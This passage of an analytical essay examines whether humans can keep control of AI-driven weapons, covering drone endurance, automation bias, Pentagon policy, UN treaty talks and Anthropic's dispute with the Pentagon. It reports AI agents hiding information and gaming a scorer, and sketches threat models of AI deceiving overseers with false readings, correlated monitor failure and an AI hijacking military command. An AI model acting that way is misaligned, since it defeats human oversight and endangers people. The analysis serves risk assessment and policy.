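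In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot and said it might be the last one. A commenter suggested more simply that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that hiding information or influencing the scorer helped them do that. The two views are compatible, because an agent can exceed its authority without seeking power for its own sake. If military machines ignored the limits of their mission, their commander would hardly be reassured that they did so to complete it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

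These incidents are only partly informative about weapons. Software agents can try thousands of approaches with almost no consequences when they fail, while a drone that tries something foolish usually destroys itself. OpenAI's agents were skilled at hacking and had been told to hack, whereas the program that steers a drone into a lorry can't write messages or plan anything. The agents were also trying to pass a test, and nothing in the report suggests that their goals included harming people or holding territory.

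The evidence is more relevant to software that plans missions and assigns targets, because armed forces would want that software to have many of the same abilities. It would have to coordinate large numbers of machines and keep trying when a plan failed. It would also sometimes receive impossible orders, such as an order to destroy a launcher that had already left.

### Dependence that nobody decided on

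People could lose control of a machine force gradually, without a hostile AI or even an accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run them. A state that depends on its citizens for soldiers and taxes has to give some weight to their interests. If machines supply the soldiers and most of the wealth, the state has less reason to do so, and citizens have less power to insist. Competition pushes every state and company to replace people with machines, and each of them may be acting sensibly at every step.

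An army could become too dependent on machines to switch them off safely, without anyone noticing when this happened. Suppose a country needs at least 70 per cent of its present strength to deter its neighbour. It can safely switch off all its machines only while they do no more than 30 per cent of the fighting. Ministers could raise that share from 29 to 31 per cent by approving what looks like just another equipment order. If machines eventually do 60 per cent of the work of a 200,000-strong army, replacing them would require 120,000 soldiers. At 30,000 extra recruits a year, that would take four years, during which the neighbour might attack.

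Depending on machines doesn't put them in command as long as they only do what people tell them. Armies already depend on radios and satellites and could not fight well without them, but a satellite doesn't choose targets. If software that chose targets began to behave in ways its owners disliked, they could still give it other orders, but they would have to put up with the behavior or risk losing a war by shutting the software down. A government could avoid this choice by training soldiers before it withdrew any machines, provided that its rival gave it enough time.

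Dependence can also affect what leaders know. Lawfare reports that the deputy director of the CIA expects the agency to have "AI co-workers" within a couple of years, which would help draft its key judgements. If the same kind of system also assessed how well the army's machines were working, ministers would have no independent basis for deciding to withdraw them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) on loss of control borrows Hemingway's description of bankruptcy, "gradually, and then suddenly". With an army, the sudden loss of control might come when a minister first tried to switch the machines off.

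### Narrow programs on separate networks

Sceptics have a good reply to much of this. Today's autonomous weapons run small programs that recognise a few kinds of object. Such a program might attack the wrong target, but it can't plan to overthrow a government. Armed forces also keep important systems off the internet, and they don't want weapons that might attack their own side, so they have strong reason to do their own safety research as autonomy increases. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that technical limits, institutional inertia and difficulty integrating new systems hold back military AI in general, not just autonomous drones.

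This describes the drones in Ukraine well, but ARI is less worried about the narrow programs. It points out that fully autonomous weapons are not new, and considers the urgent problem to be the use of modern AI in a much wider range of military work than the older, more limited systems. A weapon's narrowness also offers little protection if a more capable system commands it, because planning software can direct 10,000 simple drones by sending them coordinates.

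Keeping networks separate helps, but it has failed before. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, reached a plant that had no internet connection, most likely on a USB stick. It also showed technicians normal readings while the machines were breaking. The LessWrong post *Stuxnet, not Skynet* imagines an AI deceiving a whole society this way, showing people reassuring screens while it runs the factories and military drones. This would require an AI to deceive everyone at once, which is far more than Stuxnet managed. Still, a general whose drones are 500 kilometres away sees only what their cameras and software send, and can't check it by looking out of a window.

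Human control also depends on how carefully armed forces check their systems. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its central efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk to civilians. The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves towards autonomous warfare* reports that Pentagon planners worry about manipulation and unintended behaviour. Armies want to control their weapons, but an army in a hurry may still not pay for enough tests.

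### Whether rival forces would stop it

If a machine force turned on its owners, the rest of the army, other countries and other AI systems could all fight it. In a reply to *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, one reader argued that the story fails if "my good AI will stop your bad AI", or if people keep control of dangerous machines such as robot factories and killer drones.

This works only if the other AI systems don't fail in the same way at the same time. In the scenarios that end well, Christiano expects good AI to keep bad AI in check, but he worries that many systems could fail together because developers train them by similar methods. If an army's targeting software and the software that monitors it come from the same model, they may share the same faults, and adding more monitors built on that model wouldn't help much.

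Systems that shared a fault would still have to act together. Each would have to find out, without alerting anyone, whether the others would join in. That is an obstacle for AI systems from rival countries, and any method they could use to verify each other's intentions might also help people verify those intentions. The Hugging Face incident weakens this argument somewhat, because the agents there included several different models and hundreds of them were cooperating within days. However, they all worked for one company and had the same goal.

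Foreign armies would have strong reasons to destroy a rogue force, but they might not recognise it as one. If a country's drones crossed the border, the neighbour would probably assume the government had sent them and would strike back at the government. The retaliation would then weaken the people trying to regain control.

### How long a drone unit could fight without its crews

The most practical reply is that machines need people to charge, load and repair them. Without crews, a machine force would stop, and how soon it did so would depend on its supplies of power, ammunition and spare parts.

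This example uses a hypothetical unit with 60 reusable reconnaissance drones, 2,000 single-use attack drones and 20 armed ground robots. The attack drones are charged, loaded and ready to launch by themselves. The figures below are assumptions, chosen to be realistic for small machines.

| Part of the unit | Assumption | How long it lasts without crews |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance drones that can't recharge | Each flies for 30 minutes, with ten in the air at a time | 3 hours |
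| Reconnaissance drones with automatic charging stations | Each flies 16 times a day, and 1 per cent of flights end in a crash or breakdown | Half are gone after a little over 4 days |
| Ground robots standing guard | A 2-kilowatt-hour battery and a 20-watt draw | About 4 days |
| Attack drones | The unit launches 200 a day | 10 days |

Without charging stations, the unit is nearly blind by the first afternoon, though its attack drones can still look for targets with their own cameras. Charging stations let it fight fairly well for several days, but it has used up its weapons by the tenth day. The second row is calculated by compounding the losses from each flight. If a drone has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each flight and makes 16 flights a day, its chance of surviving a day is 0.99^16, or 85 per cent, and its chance of surviving four days is about a half.

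An army that ran down in ten days could not conquer and hold a country, so the sceptic is right about a long war. But a coup may need only three days, and 2,000 attack drones could do enormous damage in that time. A hostile AI could also choose when to start, and would presumably wait until the batteries and stores were full.

Automation would lengthen these times. If a person takes five minutes to unpack, charge and arm an attack drone, preparing 200 a day takes about 17 hours of work. Robots at a quarter of human speed would need about 67 hours, so four of them working 20 hours a day could do it. With 10,000 more drones in a depot, the unit could then keep launching for 60 days instead of ten. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that humanoid robots would be more useful to a hostile AI for operating machines built for people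 than as weapons.

Humanoid robots aren't ready to keep a machine force armed and working without people. In May 2026, the American company Foundation released a video of its humanoid robot, Phantom, loading a mortar. Duncan (2026) notes in *Killer robots are on the horizon* that it moved gingerly. A robot that can load a mortar for a camera may not be able to do it 200 times a day in the rain, and somebody would have to repair the robot. Once the force had used up its stored supplies, it would need factories to make more, and those would need either willing workers or AI that was close to self-sufficient.

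All these times also assume that the crews leave, and they would leave only if they knew something was wrong. A technician at a depot receives her orders on a screen and seldom meets the officer who sends them. If an AI took over the unit's command system, the orders might look the same as the day before, and she would keep charging batteries and packing explosives until someone she trusted told her to stop.

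## Whether human control over weapons can be kept

A technician who keeps charging batteries for a force that no longer obeys its government is working under arrangements that someone else made years earlier. A government that saw the danger in time could make different arrangements. The fourth premise of the argument from human involvement assumes that people who want to keep control of their weapons can do so, and therefore that such a government would succeed.

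### Lee's proposal and what it would cost

Lee would keep AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure, whatever its aims. In a discussion on his newsletter, Understanding AI, he called this a better response than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. The advantage is that nobody has to understand what goes on inside an AI system, because a program with no access to missiles can't fire them.

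One reader replied that keeping AI out of the physical world was a much bigger request than Lee made it sound, like telling someone who worries about car accidents to avoid cars. It would sacrifice a great deal of productivity. If developers could instead align AI with what people want, people would give up less in the long run. The reader admitted that alignment might not work, and was willing to consider Lee's proposal in that case.

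This objection is strong for infrastructure but weak for weapons. A country that barred AI from its power grid, warehouses and lorries would lose output every year. If it barred AI only from missiles and armed drones, it would lose almost no output, though its army would fight less well and more of its soldiers might die. The two remedies also address different dangers, because a machine that did exactly what its commander wanted would still help a commander who was planning a coup.

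It is hard to say what counts as key infrastructure. Another reader pointed out that workers in an Amazon warehouse already follow a computer's instructions on what to pack, so an AI that got into the system could send goods anywhere without their noticing. Lee found the example interesting but couldn't see how it would lead to an AI taking over the world. Someone else suggested that repair robots should take commands only from an operator on site, who could run up to ten of them, and that military robots should take commands only from an officer. That would preserve most of the economic benefit. A further reply noted that an inspector can easily see dexterous hands but can't easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection. A ban on dexterous robots would be easier to enforce but far more expensive.

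Armed forces have already put AI into weapons, so Lee's proposal would now mean removing it. Most governments that want to reassure the public make the weaker promise that a person will remain responsible for the decision to attack.

### What a person's approval achieves

Human approval prevents mistakes only if the person catches them. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. An officer who catches 60 of the errors still approves 40 wrongful attacks, while one who catches 5 approves 95. In both cases, the records would show that a human approved every attack.

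People tend to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges and respond to events in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that also monitored the gauges and was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, while students without an aid noticed 97 per cent of the same events. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable gauges contradicted it. Trained crews with lives at stake may do better than students, but they may also have less time to look at the gauges.

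How much time people need depends on what they have to judge. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting one to 20 seconds, and asked them to reconstruct the scene from above. The participants placed the cars more accurately the longer they watched, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), which cites this study, concludes that people can't form even a minimal picture of a situation in under about three seconds, and that they gain little after seven. These times seem too short for decisions about weapons, since it is easier to see where a car is than to tell whether a man carrying something long is a soldier or a farmer.

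Two accidents in Iraq in 2003 show how human approval can fail even when an army is trying to strengthen it. An American Patriot air-defence battery, whose operator had less than ten seconds to react, shot down a British Tornado. The army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before the system could fire. Soon afterwards, a tactical director ordered launchers back to ready status. According to ARI, he meant only to prepare, but the order triggered an automatic launch, and the missile hit another friendly aircraft. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the order would do this.

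The reports about Israel's Lavender system describe officers approving targets without any such emergency. Besides the 20-second checks, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an internal review had found the system wrong about roughly one person in ten, and that officers often confirmed only that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody was one. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who must examine every target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because officers under pressure may skip an examination that the rules require, but only the army's own records could settle the matter.

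If the journalists' sources are right, careful checks would have been feasible. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. Five minutes each would take about 3,100 hours, or 39 eight-hour days for ten officers.

Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) notes that Lavender and a related system, The Gospel, help people identify targets but do not attack on their own. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would therefore not apply to them. To close that gap, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes stricter oversight for any system that uses machine learning and contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person approves the result.

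More time may not help an officer catch a model's errors. The models are partly opaque, so she can't follow the reasoning behind a recommendation, and their performance can drop sharply in places that differ from those where engineers tested them. The software's confidence score may not fall when this happens. An officer who sees only the software's map and score could study them for an hour without finding the error. She needs information that didn't come from the same model, such as live video or a report from a soldier nearby.

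An army could test whether its officers catch mistakes when they approve targets. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see how many the screeners catch. Similarly, a headquarters could add known false targets to its officers' queue, use a separate block to prevent any attack on them, and count how many the officers reject. If the officers approved most of the false targets, the army would know that their involvement was only formal.

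### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't set a fixed level, so a commander who studies an area and then releases drones to attack any tank they find there might satisfy it without seeing any of the targets.

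Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent. The requirement is a real obstacle for weapons that aren't urgently needed, but the Pentagon set it by directive and can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

In its April 2026 report, ARI still treated the January 2023 text as current policy. It noted that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had called for adopting AI at "wartime speed", and warned that rules become harder to impose once programmes have suppliers, budgets and units that depend on them. ARI therefore wants Congress to require a minimum of human involvement by law.

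### The treaty talks in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 member states have discussed the subject for more than a decade. In 1995, members banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. No army had yet used these lasers widely, which shows that states can ban a weapon early, although few armies badly wanted this one.

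Campaigners want governments to act before armies come to rely on autonomous weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations call for a protocol that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and on those that target people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban in July 2026 and wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of that year.

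An expert group agreed in September on a report containing possible elements of an agreement. According to RBC-Ukraine, the American and Russian delegations had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and had removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that a group of 50 states proposed in October to hold 25 days of negotiations in 2027. The United States wanted to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines instead, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

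The convention's review conference, which meets every five years, opened on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over when observers could speak. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that after an all-night session ending on 21 November, the delegates settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. They have two years to do this. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said that a binding treaty was still possible.

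| Position in autumn 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Negotiate a binding treaty within a year | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama |
| Support a new protocol or are willing to accept one | Many others, including Ukraine, China and Iran |
| Oppose a binding treaty or prefer a non-binding agreement | Russia, the United States, Israel, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey |
| Accounts conflict | France, Germany |

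France and Germany joined the October call for negotiations, but Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, also citing the Guardian, lists them among the states that argued for a non-binding deal. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates looked for a compromise.

China may give up little by supporting a ban on autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an influential definition under which a weapon counts as autonomous only if it can expand its own capabilities beyond what people expect. China has proposed a definition of this kind, and a ban based on it would cover almost no existing weapons. The Pentagon's definition, by contrast, covers even the Harpy drone.

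The consensus rule would make agreement difficult even if no state openly opposed a text. If each of 128 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting it, the chance that all of them did would be 0.99^128, or about 28 per cent.

No single state can block a resolution of the UN General Assembly. In December 2024, 166 states voted for one on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations. These resolutions aren't binding, but they show that a treaty outside the convention would have many willing members. States banned cluster bombs through such a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Lithuania left in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise restrain mainly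 the countries least likely to build a robot army.

### Why compliance is hard to check

Inspectors can count missile silos because silos are large, expensive and hard to move. But human approval may be only a setting in a drone's software, which nobody can see from outside. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the same loitering munition may wait for a person's authorisation on one mission and attack by itself on the next.

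Suppose a country has 10,000 drones and secretly runs forbidden software on 1 per cent of them. Inspectors who examined 50 drones at random would have about a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one that runs it, and examining about 300 would raise that chance to 95 per cent. Inspecting that many is feasible if the country cooperates, but the country could install the forbidden software on the whole fleet the day after the inspectors left. It would also be reluctant to show them the code, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognised tanks could learn to fool it.

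Investigators sometimes recover evidence after an attack, as they did from the unencrypted computers in Russian drones, but other manufacturers can encrypt theirs. Armies could also keep sealed records of who approved each attack and open them if someone alleged a violation. These records would show that an officer pressed a button, but not whether he looked at the target first.

A limit on the number or range of armed drones would be easier to verify, since inspectors can count machines and measure fuel tanks. But it would also restrict the weapons that armies most want, including remotely controlled ones that raise no question of autonomy. Lee's readers found the same choice with robots, where the least restrictive rule was the hardest to check. Without reliable checks, a treaty would do little to calm governments' fear of a rival, which pushes them to automate.

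Governments have made narrower promises. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can verify that the other is keeping its promise, but both have little reason to break it because a machine that launched missiles by mistake would endanger its own country.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

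Companies that supply AI can set their own limits on its use. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military began using its Claude models on classified systems. The company's terms excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop these limits and allow all lawful uses, but it refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though he did not object to such weapons in principle.

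On 3 March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The label, usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers, also let the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

The Pentagon has a serious argument. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it told the court that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had called a possible operation a breach of its terms. Soldiers might die if a model refused requests during a battle. In a democracy, elected leaders and the law normally decide what the armed forces may do, not a private company. But the Pentagon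 could have acted on these concerns by ending the contract and buying from someone else, whereas the designation also put pressure on Anthropic's other customers.

The courts have reached different results under the two laws. On 27 August, a federal court in California struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. By then the government had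 dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The judges considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory offer updates.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court agrees, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude from its contracts.

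Anthropic's rivals xAI and OpenAI accepted terms that it had rejected, agreeing to all lawful uses of their systems. OpenAI's agreement was announced shortly after the talks with Anthropic broke down. Its published terms rule out using its systems to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This is weaker than Anthropic's condition because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI's limit also depends on rules that the Pentagon can change.

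A supplier's refusal protects people much less than a soldier's refusal in a coup. One soldier can stop a coup that needs everybody's help, but a ministry that needs only one supplier fails only if every supplier refuses. If each of four suppliers independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse is about 6 per cent. The September ruling also makes refusal riskier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government might now use the same power against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operations.

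The case also complicates a proposal to guard against coups by training military AI to refuse illegal orders. The Pentagon treated the possibility of a model refusing as a security risk, and the majority accepted this as reasonable. The refusals in evidence did not involve illegal orders. But a buyer who wants a model that never hesitates in battle will probably get one that would also obey orders to carry out a coup.

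### Limits in the law, the contract and the machine

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defences against fast attacks would be exempt.

Requiring five seconds for human review would slow an army only slightly, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in that time. But the rule would achieve little by itself. ARI argues that Patriot operators had no meaningful control when they had ten seconds or less, which is twice its proposed minimum. The 20-second checks reported in Gaza were four times as long as the rule would require. ARI acknowledges that five seconds is a bare minimum, and that operators also need training, a clear display and superiors who want them to question the machine. The proposal's main benefit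 is that it would make human approval the legal default, so somebody would have to justify each exception, though exceptions could become routine in a long war.

Its other proposal, certification before purchase, looks more useful. A manufacturer would have to document what data it had used to train a system, where it had tested it, how it fails and which missions it is unsuitable for. For example, the image recognition in the Pentagon's Maven system had been trained mostly on pictures from the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine until engineers added pictures from there. With a certificate, commanders would have known this in advance.

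Certification would be hard to keep current because an update can change how a system behaves. Officials would have to repeat the tests after every significant update, and Ukrainian manufacturers sometimes change their software within weeks. ARI also wants systems to meet a standard of explainability, but nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches its conclusions. A standard strict enough to rule out systems whose decisions the buyer can't check would therefore exclude most modern AI.

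People can limit where and for how long a weapon operates without understanding its software. The Red Cross has recommended such limits since 2021. A drone that can fly for 30 minutes at 100 kilometres an hour could attack anywhere within 50 kilometres, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. If it must stay within two kilometres of a chosen point, the area shrinks to less than 13 square kilometres, and a commander can find out who is there. A Hague convention set a similar limit in 1907, allowing unanchored naval mines only if they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them.

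A limit on area works only if the drone can determine its position, which is difficult when the enemy jams satellite navigation. A limit on time needs only a clock, which engineers could keep separate from the main computer so that no software could extend the mission.

The independent off-switch that Forethought recommends would usually need a radio link, so it would be least reliable where jamming is heavy, which is also where armies use autonomous weapons most. A safer design would make a ground robot stop working every morning unless an officer entered a new code. A force that was no longer under control would then shut down within a day if the officers withheld their codes. But an enemy could disable a garrison by cutting it off from the officers who hold the codes. Commanders would therefore ask for longer intervals between codes, and a robot that needs a new code only once a week could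 keep fighting throughout a three-day coup.
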